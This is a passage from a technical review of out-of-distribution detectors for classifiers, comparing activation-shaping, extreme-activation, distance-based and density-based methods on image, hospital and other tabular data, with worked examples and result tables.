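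*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) reports a similar drop in ASH's performance. Its AUROC was 83.7% on an ImageNet ResNet-50, 53.4% on the transformer Swin-B and 36.8% on a ViT. The paper describes the ViT result as near chance, but 36.8% is well below 50%, which means ASH tended to rank out-of-distribution inputs as more in-distribution than the real in-distribution ones. ReAct still reached 81.8% on the ViT. The paper attributes ASH's failure to layer normalisation. ReLU networks leave many activations at zero, whereas a transformer's activations are spread over all units and can be positive or negative.

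The formula for r suggests how this could happen. Before its learned adjustments are applied, layer normalisation makes each input's activations add up to zero. The numerator of r is then zero, so exp(r) is always 1 and scaling does nothing. The only remaining effect is to remove activations, including the negative ones that the final layer was trained to use. In practice the learned adjustments shift the sum, but the results of Zhao and colleagues fit this explanation. On ViT-B, ASH-S scored 18.5% and ASH-P, which has no scaling, scored 21.2%.

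SCALE removes no activations and did much less damage in Yang and colleagues' comparison, scoring 71.0% on the ViT and 85.0% on Swin-B. Regmi also notes that activation-shaping detectors generalise poorly from one network design to another.

### Why no single rule fits all OOD data

The best rule also depends on the OOD data, as Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which extends a conference paper from 2025. They look for a shaped activation ã that separates ID from OOD inputs and discards other information. They minimise

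L = −D + α·[I(a; ã) − β·I(ã; y)]

D measures how far apart the ID and OOD distributions of ã are, and y indicates whether the input is OOD. I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The constants α and β set how strongly the formula favours simple activations and how much OOD information those activations must retain.

If ID and OOD activations both follow normal distributions and α is large, the best rule levels off for high activations, as ReAct does. If the OOD activations follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the best rule also sets small activations to zero, as ASH does. So a rule that works on one kind of OOD data can be wrong for another, even on the same network.

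These calculations assume that units are independent and that ID activations are normally distributed. They explain the shape of the rules better than they predict a score. Mondal and colleagues also propose a flexible rule with seven parameters, but they tune it on both ID and OOD examples. To tune this rule, a hospital would have to guess what its future OOD patients will look like or use artificial examples.

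Regmi instead adjusts SCALE to each input. On a ResNet-50, Regmi found that small changes to a few pixels shifted the largest activations more for OOD images than for ID images. The method therefore applies less scaling to inputs whose activations shift a lot. Across eight ImageNet networks, its AUROC was on average 9.0% higher than that of Zhao and colleagues' rule on near-OOD images and 3.4% higher on far-OOD images. Applying the method to a table would require defining a small change for variables as different as age and admission type.

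### What happens when activations grow

The failure on corrupted hospital records has a different cause from the one on image transformers. The plain hospital MLP uses ReLUs, so its activations are never negative, as ASH requires. But ASH still did no better than energy on this model.

On such a network, an extreme input value can make the logits grow without limit unless the rule limits the activations. Suppose the corrupted record multiplies every activation by 1,000. ASH keeps the same units, with activations 1,000 times larger. In SCALE, the numerator and denominator of r grow equally, so the factor exp(r) stays the same. DICE removes the same weights whatever the input. Under all three rules, the logits still grow in proportion to the activations, which only ReAct limits.

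*Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) includes results for three of the four rules on the tabular ResNet. After the researchers multiplied one variable in eICU records by 1,000, Energy scored 13.2%, DICE 10.0%, ASH 14.4% and ReAct 76.1%. This pattern is expected from the argument. Capping large activations, as ReAct does, changes the ranking from strongly reversed to fairly good, which is direct evidence that large activations cause much of the reversal in this test.

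A cap doesn't guarantee a good ranking, however. In the five-unit example, making the OOD input's activations ten times as large gives (2, 0, 40, 3, 1). ReAct reduces these to (1, 0, 1, 1, 1), for a logit of 4.0. The ordinary input's logit is 3.8, so the OOD input again looks slightly more familiar. The outcome depends on how many units reach the cap, and further scaling doesn't change it once every nonzero unit has done so.

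Something similar may have happened on a table about diabetic eye disease in the same study. As the factor rose from 10 to 1,000, Energy's AUROC on the tabular ResNet fell from 35.1% to 18.5%, while ReAct's hardly moved, from 44.3% to 42.8%. The cap prevented most of the decline, but ReAct still did worse than chance at detecting the corrupted records.

### Using extreme activations as a warning

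Capping also discards information, because afterwards an activation of 4 is indistinguishable from one of 4,000. Azizmalayeri and colleagues keep this information and add it to the OOD score. Their correction, CEA, short for "capturing extreme activations", measures how far the activations exceed a threshold τ:

CEA(x) = ‖max(a(x) − τ, 0)‖₂

S_new(x) = S(x) + λ·CEA(x)

The first formula subtracts τ from every activation, replaces negative results with zero, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared results. With τ = 1.5, the ordinary input in the five-unit example gets 0 and the original OOD input gets 2.5. S can be the score of any detector.

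The threshold is 1.1 times a high percentile of the activations on ordinary validation data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used the 99.9th percentile for tables and the 99.999th for images. The weight λ makes both terms equally large on average for these ordinary inputs:

λ = |average of S / average of CEA|

Neither setting requires OOD examples. Ordinary inputs rarely exceed the threshold, so the average CEA is usually small and λ is large. One clearly excessive activation can then outweigh the original score.

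A theorem gives a reason to look at the penultimate layer. If a network has a linear last layer and scaling the input makes the probability of one class approach 1, then at least one penultimate activation must grow without limit. This is because a softmax probability can approach 1 only if at least one logit grows without limit, and each logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the activations, with fixed weights.

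The theorem applies to any network architecture before the last layer. It shows that unlimited confidence implies extreme activations, but extreme activations can also occur without high confidence. The theorem also doesn't specify whether the activation grows towards plus or minus infinity. After a ReLU it can only be plus infinity, but in other networks a strongly negative activation could raise the confidence without the activation ever exceeding τ.

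The result also describes behavior in the limit. Ordinary activations can already separate the logits enough for near-certainty, so a model can make a very confident prediction for an OOD patient without triggering the correction.

### Results on five tables

The tests use eICU, MIMIC-IV and three smaller public datasets: 1,151 rows on diabetic eye disease, 13,611 dry beans of seven varieties, and 4,898 red and white wines. Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one variable at a time, repeated this for up to 50 variables, and averaged the results over three training runs. They used factors of 2 to 4 for the beans and wines, where overconfidence appeared at smaller factors. Across the five datasets, the correction improved MSP's AUROC by 45.6% on average.

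These are the results for eICU on the tabular ResNet, as AUROCs in percent:

| Detector | × 10 | × 10, corrected | × 1,000 | × 1,000, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 47.9 | 69.5 | 13.2 | 93.6 |
| Energy | 46.4 | 69.2 | 13.2 | 93.6 |
| DICE | 42.2 | 67.0 | 10.0 | 93.4 |
| ASH | 47.2 | 69.5 | 14.4 | 93.5 |
| ReAct | 61.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 93.6 |
| kNN | 72.0 | 74.7 | 89.5 | 93.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.8 | 77.6 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
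| Gram | 35.4 | 55.0 | 6.8 | 24.0 |

At a factor of 1,000, every corrected detector except Gram scores between 93.3% and 93.6%. Before the correction, these detectors ranged from 10.0% to 93.6%. The choice of original detector therefore hardly affects the result, which comes almost entirely from the added term. Testing CEA alone would show whether the original score still contributes anything here.

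The size of the excess also seems to matter little. In another eICU test with the same factor, Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced the square root of the sum of squares with a count of the activations above the threshold. With this version of the correction, MSP's AUROC was 88.2% instead of 88.4%. For gross errors, the correction is in effect a range check on activations instead of input values.

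An activation combines many variables, so an unusual combination of individually normal values might push it outside its usual range. A check on activations could therefore catch cases that a check on inputs might miss. The corruption test does not measure this advantage because the altered value is often extreme by itself.

The correction is less useful for a misplaced decimal point. At a factor of ten, corrected MSP reaches 69.5%, while Mahalanobis distance reaches 77.8% without correction. The correction also adds nothing to Mahalanobis distance at larger factors, because that detector already gives high scores to distant activations.

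Gram compares products of activations with the ranges of those products in the training data. A product of two activations grows faster than either activation, so Gram's score may move in the wrong direction faster than the added term can grow.

The correction also helped when the two datasets were the hospital databases MIMIC-IV and eICU. It raised MSP's AUROC by an average of 41.1% and lifted every detector above 50%. The gain was larger with MIMIC-IV as the training database, where the confidence scores had been reversed. Many eICU patients must therefore produce activations beyond the range of ordinary MIMIC-IV patients. This supports the idea that extreme activations cause the reversed ranking of real patients as well as corrupted records. Whether these activations come from extreme measurements or from unusual combinations of measurements is still unknown.

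Some ordinary patients also have activations above the threshold. If a layer has 200 units that exceed their 99.9th percentiles independently, about 18% of ordinary patients have at least one such activation. Raising the threshold by 10% lowers this share. Large activations also often occur together, which lowers it further, but a hospital would need to measure the false alarms on its own patients.

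### Changing the training or the network

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also applied the correction to plain networks trained with LogitNorm, which holds the length of the logit vector constant in the loss function, so making all logits larger doesn't reduce the loss. On eICU with a factor of 1,000, MSP scored 64.6% after this training, compared with about 14% for an ordinary MLP in the hospital benchmark. The correction raised the score to 89.9%.

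On the tabular eye-disease dataset, MSP scored 31.7% and ReAct only 9.1% with LogitNorm training, while the correction raised them to 90.0% and 89.1%. LogitNorm changes the training, but the network is still piecewise affine. It can reduce overconfidence on inputs near the training data without ruling it out further away. ReAct's low score shows that capping activations can also become harmful when the training method changes.

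The correction made little difference with the tabular transformer. On eICU at a factor of 1,000, MSP rose from 71.7% to 73.5%. Based on the theorem, this may be because layer normalisation directly before the last layer would keep the activations within limits. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute the result more generally to the transformer's non-linear functions. With the correction, the tabular ResNet reached 93.6%, well above the transformer.

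ASH scored 70.5% on this transformer, close to energy's 71.4%, although it fails badly on image transformers. The last steps before the final layer may matter more than whether the network is a transformer. For instance, a ReLU after the normalisation would remove the negative activations that cause problems for ASH.

### The same tests on photographs

Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a plain MLP and a convolutional image network, ResNet-32, on the same photographs to separate the effect of the data from that of the network. They then ran three tests. In the first, they multiplied a single input variable by ten, presumably one colour value of one pixel. The second was an adversarial attack, which changed each pixel by at most 32 of its 255 steps to make the classifier confidently wrong. The third used images from other datasets. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

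| Test and detector | CIFAR-10, MLP | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | CIFAR-100, MLP | CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold value, MSP | 14.3 | 88.0 | 8.0 | 29.0 |
| Tenfold value, corrected MSP | 90.0 | 99.3 | 84.7 | 97.6 |
| Tenfold value, Mahalanobis | 97.9 | 99.8 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Attack, MSP | 11.0 | 0.2 | 11.1 | 2.0 |
| Attack, corrected MSP | 39.0 | 74.4 | 31.7 | 91.5 |
| Other images, MSP | 57.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 | 75.0 |
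| Other images, corrected MSP | 59.1 | 88.7 | 50.9 | 75.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the MLP reverses the ranking of altered photographs almost as strongly as the plain hospital network reverses the ranking of corrupted records. The ResNet-32 scores 88.0% with the same data and detector. The failure therefore does not require tabular data, and changing the network can turn a reversed ranking into a good one.

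The choice of network does not fully explain the failures, though. The ResNet-32 also fails on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 29.0%. This dataset also consists of small photographs, but has 100 classes instead of ten. The activations still contain enough information to detect the out-of-distribution inputs, since Mahalanobis distance reaches 98.7%. A convolutional network can thus be just as misleading as an MLP, which is consistent with the proof for ReLU networks. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is less informative because all detectors score between 34% and 68% before the correction. Most of its pixels are black, so multiplying them by ten probably changes nothing.

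No camera produces a pixel ten times above its limit, so the results for other images are more relevant in practice. In those results, the ResNet-32 again does far better than the MLP on CIFAR-10, with 88.4% against 57.3%. The MLP may do worse partly because it is a weaker classifier, since plain MLPs usually recognise photographs much less accurately than convolutional networks. The attack can also make image networks reverse the ranking without impossible pixel values, but it requires someone to search for the worst possible change.

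The correction hardly helps the ResNet-32 with images from other datasets. Most of these images probably don't push its activations far beyond the usual range, so the correction has nothing to detect. It also barely improved the energy score on the CIFAR-10 MLP in the tenfold test, from 3.9% to 4.4%.

The formulas may explain that second failure. MSP's score cannot fall below −1, so any growing term eventually outweighs it. Energy can keep falling as the logits grow, so the correction must grow faster than energy falls. Energy can also be positive or negative, so its average on ordinary inputs may lie close to zero, which would make λ small and the correction too weak.

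Azizmalayeri and colleagues again conclude that varied training data reduce overconfidence. One of their reasons is that the correction makes less difference for real OOD images with CIFAR-100 than with CIFAR-10. But a small gain from the correction doesn't show that the detector worked well without it. On both networks, uncorrected MSP has a lower AUROC with CIFAR-100 than with CIFAR-10 in the tenfold test and on images from other datasets.

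### Few direct measurements

These results come almost entirely from AUROCs, which measure how well a detector works but not how the activations are distributed. Direct measurements of activations exist mainly for image networks. Sun and colleagues plotted the activations of a ResNet-50, and Xu and colleagues tested whether activations follow a normal distribution. Yang and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a ViT. They found that a few units in the convolutional network spiked above ReAct's cap for OOD images, while the ViT's activations were symmetric and did not clearly differ between ID and OOD images.

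None of these studies compares the activations of image networks with those of tabular networks. The idea that tables produce a different distribution with fewer zeros or heavier tails is therefore only a weak inference so far. The results for ReAct and the correction show that large activations matter on tables, but Sun and colleagues also found large OOD activations on photographs. The two kinds of data could differ in how large these activations become or how many units they affect.

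Researchers could make a fairly simple direct comparison by training MLPs of the same size on eICU and CIFAR-10. For ordinary inputs, corrupted inputs and real OOD data, they would record the share of activations at zero, the ratio of mean to standard deviation, and the share above the 99.9th ID percentile. If the two networks differed little on ordinary inputs but strongly on corrupted ones, the lack of limits on table values would be a better explanation than a general difference in the shape of the activations.

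## Why do distance and density methods often do better, and when do they fail?

On corrupted hospital records, Mahalanobis distance detected the error from the same activations that raised the MSP score. Distance measures how far an input is from the training data, while confidence depends on whether the change in the input favours one class over the others. A large error usually increases both. But distance also depends on how the data are scaled, how well the covariance is estimated, and what information about the input the network retains.

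### How distance and confidence rise together

The Mahalanobis score treats the activations of each class c as a bell-shaped cloud around their average μ_c. All the clouds share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

S_Maha(x) = min_c (a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

The inverse Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. The kNN score assumes no particular shape. It is the distance to the kth-closest training example, whose activations are a₍ₖ₎:

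S_kNN(x) = ‖a − a₍ₖ₎‖

If an error moves the activations from a class average by t·v, the gap between two logits changes by t·(w·v), where w is the difference between the two classes' output weights. The squared Mahalanobis distance to that average becomes t²·vᵀΣ⁻¹v. A large t usually puts one class's logit far ahead, which raises confidence, but it also increases the distance regardless of which class is ahead.

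The toy network from the discussion of extreme values has the activations ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 2.5). The table gives the Euclidean distance between each input's activations and those of an ordinary input, x = 1.

| x | Activations | Distance | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | (0, 0) | 3.6 | 0.50 |
| −10 | (0, 0) | 3.6 | 0.50 |
| 1 | (1, 3.5) | 0 | 0.55 |
| 10 | (10, 12.5) | 12.7 | 0.92 |
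| 100 | (100, 102.5) | 140 | nearly 1 |

The distance clearly flags large positive errors, even as the confidence approaches 100%. It is less reliable for negative errors, because both units switch off and the distance stops growing.

### Distance in PPCA and autoencoders

PPCA applies the same idea to the input variables. Let u_j be its main directions, λ_j the variances of the training data along them, and σ² the one small variance it assumes for all other directions. Apart from constants, its negative log-likelihood is half of

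Σⱼ (u_jᵀ(x − μ))² / λ_j + ‖r‖² / σ²

where r is the part of x − μ outside the main directions. This is a Mahalanobis distance with a simplified covariance. Unlike deep feature modelling, PPCA also counts movement along the main directions.

For an autoencoder that compresses x with a function f and rebuilds it with a function g, the reconstruction error is

S_AE(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

Far from the training data, a ReLU autoencoder's output is Ax + b for some matrix A, by the same argument about regions that applies to classifiers. The reconstruction error then grows without limit along a direction v unless Av = v, meaning the autoencoder reproduces movement along v exactly. With a code of 20 numbers, it can do this in at most 20 independent directions, but a table with 588 columns has 588 such directions, so a large typing error will usually produce a large reconstruction error.

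### Two patients and a change of units

Suppose two patients are aged 60 and 70, and their blood creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is 1.0 and 4.0 mg/dL. The ten-year age difference matters little medically, but the second creatinine value indicates serious kidney trouble. The Euclidean distance between the patients is √(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.4, and age accounts for 92% of the squared distance.

Many laboratories report creatinine in µmol/L instead of mg/dL, which multiplies the values by 88.4. The two patients' values become 88.4 and 353.6, and the distance between the patients becomes √(10² + 265.2²) = 265.4. Creatinine now accounts for 99.9% of the squared distance. A kNN detector on these raw values could therefore pick different neighbours after a change of units that has no medical meaning.

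Mahalanobis distance doesn't have this problem if the covariance is re-estimated in the new units. With D as the diagonal matrix of conversion factors, here 1 and 88.4, the difference δ between the patients becomes Dδ and the covariance becomes DΣD. The factors cancel:

(Dδ)ᵀ(DΣD)⁻¹(Dδ) = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

For example, suppose the standard deviations are 15 years for age and 1 mg/dL for creatinine, with no correlation. Differences of 10 years and 3 mg/dL give a squared distance of (10/15)² + (3/1)² = 9.4. Converting all the creatinine values to µmol/L multiplies both the difference and the standard deviation by 88.4, so the squared distance is (10/15)² + (265.2/88.4)², which is still 9.4. But if only new patients arrive in µmol/L while the detector keeps its old mean and covariance, a normal creatinine of 88.4 lies about 87 standard deviations from an average of 1, and the detector will correctly flag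 nearly everyone.

Standardising each variable also makes Euclidean distance independent of units, but the distance still doesn't account for correlations. Suppose systolic and diastolic blood pressure have a correlation of 0.9. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2.4. For a patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on one and 1.5 below on the other, it is 45. After standardisation alone, the squared Euclidean distance is 4.5 for both patients. PPCA and autoencoders can learn relationships between variables, but they need standardised inputs because a variable with large numbers would otherwise dominate their errors.

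### Inputs or activations?

The hospital benchmark applied Mahalanobis distance to the classifier's activations, but applied PPCA and the autoencoder to the input variables. A distance on activations mostly reflects what the classifier has learned to use. This can help when a table has many columns that don't matter for the prediction, but the detector will miss changes in information the network discards.

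The toy network maps both −10 and −100 to the activations (0, 0), so it loses the difference between them. These activations are 3.6 away from those of x = 1, while the activations of an ordinary input, −2, are already 3.2 away. Larger networks can lose information even before any unit switches off. If 588 input variables feed a first layer of 200 units, the input can move in at least 388 independent directions without changing that layer. A shift in one of these directions doesn't change the prediction, so missing it does no immediate harm if the prediction is still right. But the relationship between the variables and the outcome may also have changed, and then the prediction can be wrong without any sign of it in the activations.

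A distance detector that runs on the raw inputs can miss an error in one column because irrelevant columns add noise. With ten independent, standard normal columns, the squared distance from the centre averages 10, with a standard deviation of 4.5. A value five standard deviations from its mean adds about 24 to that total, and the squared distance detects it with an AUROC above 99%. With 588 columns, the average is 588 and the standard deviation is 34, so the same error adds less than one standard deviation and the AUROC falls to about 69%. Checking the largest single deviation would still catch the error almost every time.

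### The length of the activation vector

On images, differences in the length of activation vectors can make Mahalanobis distance unreliable. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined why the score works well on some ImageNet classifiers and badly on others. If activations formed bell-shaped clouds in about 1,000 dimensions, their lengths would barely vary within a class. In a SwinV2 transformer on which the score did badly, the lengths varied widely both within and between classes. Images with short activation vectors got low OOD scores whether they were familiar or not. Lengthening the vectors of OOD images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

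Their remedy is to divide each activation vector by its length before estimating the averages and the covariance:

â = a / ‖a‖

With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the original score accepted an average of 42.5% of out-of-distribution images across 44 ImageNet classifiers. Normalisation reduced this to 34.9%. It also helped with black or single-coloured images, which tend to produce small activations. On SwinV2, it reduced the number of failed tests with simple synthetic images from 10 out of 17 to zero.

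Short activation vectors might also explain why EEG recordings without slow waves scored as more familiar than the originals under Mahalanobis distance. Slow waves make up much of EEG amplitude, so removing them may have produced smaller activations. Measuring the lengths of the activation vectors would test this.

Müller and Hein tested only image classifiers, and normalising activations could do harm when table values are corrupted. In the toy network, the normalised activations are (0.62, 0.78) at x = 10 and (0.70, 0.72) at x = 100, and they approach (0.71, 0.71) as x grows. The distance therefore levels off, much as softmax confidence does. Normalisation hides an error that mainly lengthens the activation vector if the vector's direction is normal. Müller and Hein note that kNN detectors often use normalised activations too. If the hospital benchmark's version did, that could be one reason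 kNN separated the two databases much less well than Mahalanobis distance on the plain network.

### When the covariance is unreliable

Mahalanobis distance can fail when there are too few training examples to estimate the covariance matrix. For d activations, the matrix has d(d + 1)/2 different entries, which is about two million for d = 2,000. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated this problem in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*. They used two clusters of ordinary data with 2,000 variables and 1,000 training points each, and an OOD cluster eight standard deviations from the nearer one. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance, while the local outlier factor scored above 80%.

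In that simulation, 2,000 points around two estimated averages can vary in at most 1,998 directions, so the covariance matrix has no proper inverse. With 10,000 points per cluster, Mahalanobis distance nearly matched the local outlier factor. Errors in the covariance also have less effect on the detection of distant OOD data, and in a related simulation with a shift of 32 standard deviations, they no longer mattered.

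Intensive-care data are better suited to estimating a full covariance matrix than the small time-series datasets are. The 588 columns of the 2020 tests require 173,166 entries, and MIMIC-III has 21,139 stays to estimate them from. Most of the time-series training sets contain fewer than 300 recordings, while a layer of 128 units needs 8,256 entries. This may be part of the reason deep feature modelling, which estimates only the main directions, did better on the time-series data.

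Nearly duplicate columns, which often come from summary statistics of the same measurement, cause problems even with plenty of data. If two standardised columns have a correlation of 0.999, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.045. A harmless rounding difference of 0.2 then counts as 4.5 standard deviations. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ prevents this, but it makes the score depend on units again. Maciejewski and colleagues also tried ignoring correlations. No version was best in every case, and plain Euclidean distance sometimes won on CIFAR-10.

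### Categories, gaps and clusters

Tables usually store a category as a set of columns containing zeros and ones. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain type of admission, that column has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.032. A patient with this type is almost 32 standard deviations from the average, so Mahalanobis distance on the inputs will give the patient a high score even though the type is familiar.

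A detector can also miss a new category because of how the categories are encoded. Software often omits one category's column because the others already determine it, so a patient in the omitted category has zeros in all the remaining category columns. If the software also encodes an unknown category as all zeros, the detector cannot tell the two apart.

Missing values can make a record look too normal. If a hospital fills gaps with the average, as Ulmer and colleagues did, each gap moves the record closer to the centre of the data. A record with no measurements then has a distance of zero from the centre, so a patient whose monitor was disconnected would get the most normal score possible. Adding columns that mark which values are missing lets the detector distinguish filled-in values from measured ones.

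A detector that describes several clusters with a single average can miss outliers that fall between them. Suppose a variable forms two clusters, at −5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall average is 0, so an input of 0 gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though hardly any training example lies near it. Separate averages for each class help only if the clusters match the classes, and classes such as "survived" and "died" each include many kinds of patient. kNN gives the input of 0 a high outlier score because its nearest training examples are far away. It does less well if one cluster is much sparser than another, since ordinary members of the sparse cluster also have distant neighbours. The local outlier factor corrects for that difference in density.

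### Why a density model can give OOD data a high likelihood

A more flexible density model might seem to solve the problem of clusters and odd shapes. A normalising flow, for example, turns each input x into bell-shaped noise z with a reversible function, which gives an exact likelihood:

log p(x) = log p_z(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The last term accounts for how much the function stretches or compresses the space around x.

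Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this likelihood can be higher for unfamiliar images than for images like those the model was trained on. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images needed 3.46 bits, but photographs of house numbers needed only 2.39. Two other types of model also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood. A flow trained on house numbers didn't give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

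Nalisnick and colleagues trace part of the effect to variance. If every variable in the training data follows a standard normal distribution, and the OOD data have the same centre but half the standard deviation, the OOD data lie mostly where the training density is highest. Even with a perfect model, likelihood then has an AUROC of 29.5% for one variable and 2% for ten. Mahalanobis distance and PPCA also fail here, because they give points near the centre low OOD scores. A sensor stuck near its average reading is a practical example of such data.

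*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes the failure to what flows learn from images. Each layer of a flow predicts some pixels from others, and accurate predictions raise the likelihood. Since neighbouring pixels are alike in nearly all images, a flow trained on clothing also predicts the pixels of handwritten digits well. Flows can separate two datasets if explicitly trained to, but ordinary training favours general relationships between pixels over features of the objects. Detection improved when Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on activations from an image network.

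Table columns have no neighbours in this sense, so the argument may not carry over. Kirichenko and colleagues tested two tabular datasets. According to *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026), the likelihoods of ID and OOD rows overlapped considerably, but the OOD rows had lower likelihoods on average. Detection was therefore weak, but the ranking was not reversed.

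Kim and colleagues tested a simple flow, NICE, on 47 tables from the ADBench collection. Its average AUROC of 85.8% was the highest of 14 methods, compared with 81.7% for the local outlier factor and 77.2% for PCA. NICE scored below 50% on only one table, where most of the other methods also did. NICE stretches space equally everywhere, so its likelihood ranks inputs only by the length of z, which is in effect their distance from the centre after a learned change of coordinates. NICE also did better overall than RealNVP, a more flexible flow.

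### Is it the table or the choice of outliers?

Kim and colleagues explain the difference from images by the smaller number of variables and the weaker correlations in tables. They start from a known formula. With a perfect model of the training distribution P, OOD data from a distribution Q get a higher average log-likelihood if

H(P) − H(Q) > KL(Q‖P)

H is the entropy, which is higher for more varied data, and KL measures how much Q differs from P. In the example with half the spread, each variable adds 0.69 to the left side and 0.32 to the right, so the OOD data's advantage grows with each added variable.

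One experiment tested the effect of dimension by reducing photographs to a smaller number of nearly independent components. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, the AUROC rose from 8.4% with 1,024 components to 34.9% with 30. Using fewer dimensions therefore weakened the reversal but did not remove it, since 34.9% is still below the 50% expected by chance. Many tables have 30 columns or more, so the number of columns alone cannot explain why reversed rankings are so rare in tabular data.

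The kind of outlier in the test tables may matter more. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *MACRODATA* that ADBench mostly contains outliers that resemble random noise and stand out on many variables at once. Such outliers vary more than ordinary rows, so they do not meet the entropy condition for a reversal. Data from a new hospital or a faulty sensor may not vary more in this way. In the hospital benchmark, a normalising flow reversed the ranking for patients from other wards.

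### Simple against deep detectors on 2,446 tables

Ding and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, MacrOData, to address such weaknesses. It contains 790 real tables with labelled anomalies such as fraud or machine faults, 856 tables made from classification tasks by treating one class as ordinary, and 800 synthetic tables. The detectors train only on ordinary rows. For most methods, they averaged the results over several settings instead of choosing the best setting.

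The table gives average ranks among 14 methods, where 1 is best. The ranks are based on precision, the share of flagged rows that are real outliers, and recall, the share of real outliers that the method finds.

| Detector | Type | Labelled anomalies | Synthetic tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | classical | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Average distance to k neighbours (DTE-NP) | classical | 5.9 | 6.5 |
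| kNN | classical | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Local outlier factor | classical | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| DTE-C | deep | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| ICL | deep | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| GOAD | deep | 11.0 | 11.2 |

The best classical method models ordinary data as a mixture of several Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and averages many such models, which suits data with clusters. Across all 2,446 tables, only OutFormer, a model pretrained on synthetic tables, ranked higher, and only slightly. DTE-NP comes from research on diffusion models, but Ding and colleagues show that it ranks rows in exactly the same order as their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours.

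Ding and colleagues say the deep methods that need training on each table did worse mainly because their results depend heavily on their settings. They tried only five random configurations of each method, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. But tuning usually requires labelled outliers, and a user without them can expect results closer to the average over settings. On tables with more than 100 columns, the deep methods' disadvantage in average rank shrank from 2.6 to 1.7 places.

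These results do not settle the comparison with confidence scores, because MacrOData includes no detectors that use a classifier's outputs. The benchmark also avoids some of the hardest features of hospital data, because Ding and colleagues removed rows with missing values and dropped the categorical columns from the tables with labelled anomalies.

Better activations could in principle help any distance-based detector. *Representation Learning on Out of Distribution in Tabular Data* (Ginanjar, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes tabular contrastive learning, which makes two noisy copies of each row and trains an encoder to give them similar codes from which a decoder can rebuild the row. A separate model then makes predictions from the codes. The method is meant to improve predictions on OOD rows, not to detect them, and on ten datasets its predictions on those rows were more accurate than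 those of most competitors.

This result is hard to interpret because of how Ginanjar and colleagues chose the OOD rows. They used two existing detectors and set the thresholds by eye. On Adult, a two-class income dataset, a simple classifier was right on 78% of ordinary rows but only 27% of the selected ones. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so the selection may have picked out mostly members of one class rather than unfamiliar people.

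### Testing a batch instead of one input

Some shifts are too small to recognise in one row but become clear over many. Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a density model that builds the distribution of a whole row by multiplying and averaging distributions of fewer variables. This structure, a probabilistic circuit, provides a likelihood for many groups of variables as well as for the full row. The method collects these likelihoods in a vector L(x) and compares their average over a batch of T rows with the average μ_P expected under the model:

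d = ‖(1/T) Σₜ L(xₜ) − μ_P‖

The circuit also supplies the alarm threshold, so the test needs no additional ordinary data. Bhumika and colleagues tested it on five tables, using one class as ID data and the others as OOD data. The figures are percentages of batches, and the target false alarm rate is 5%.

| Rows per batch | OOD batches detected | False alarms | Detected by full-row likelihood alone |
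|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 71.6 | 6.5 | 27.6 |
| 100 | 98.7 | 8.6 | 54.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 17.8 | 77.4 |

The test is hardly better than chance on a single row, but with 100 rows it detects nearly every new class because random differences between rows average out. The figure for batches of ten is less certain, since a separate comparison of circuit parts on the same five datasets gives 36.9% for the recommended combination.

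False alarms increase with batch size because the circuit never matches the ordinary data perfectly, and a large batch reveals even small mismatches. The method also requires discrete variables, so a hospital would first have to sort measurements such as creatinine into ranges. The hospital could then check each day's admissions for a change in equipment or patient population, but an alarm would not identify which patients' predictions to withhold.

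## How much of the gap comes from the choice of test?

Some of the gap in detector performance between images and tables may come from the tests. The far-OOD test for CIFAR-10 compares photographs of animals and vehicles with house numbers and handwritten digits, which are easy to tell apart. Clinical tests often hold out patients who resemble the training patients, and *TS-OOD* held out half the classes of each dataset. If the ID and OOD groups overlap, a low AUROC may be due more to the test than to the detector.

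Image and hospital tests also involve different kinds of change. Standard image benchmarks mostly test for irrelevant inputs and new classes, whereas a comparison of two hospitals tests for what *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) calls domain shift.

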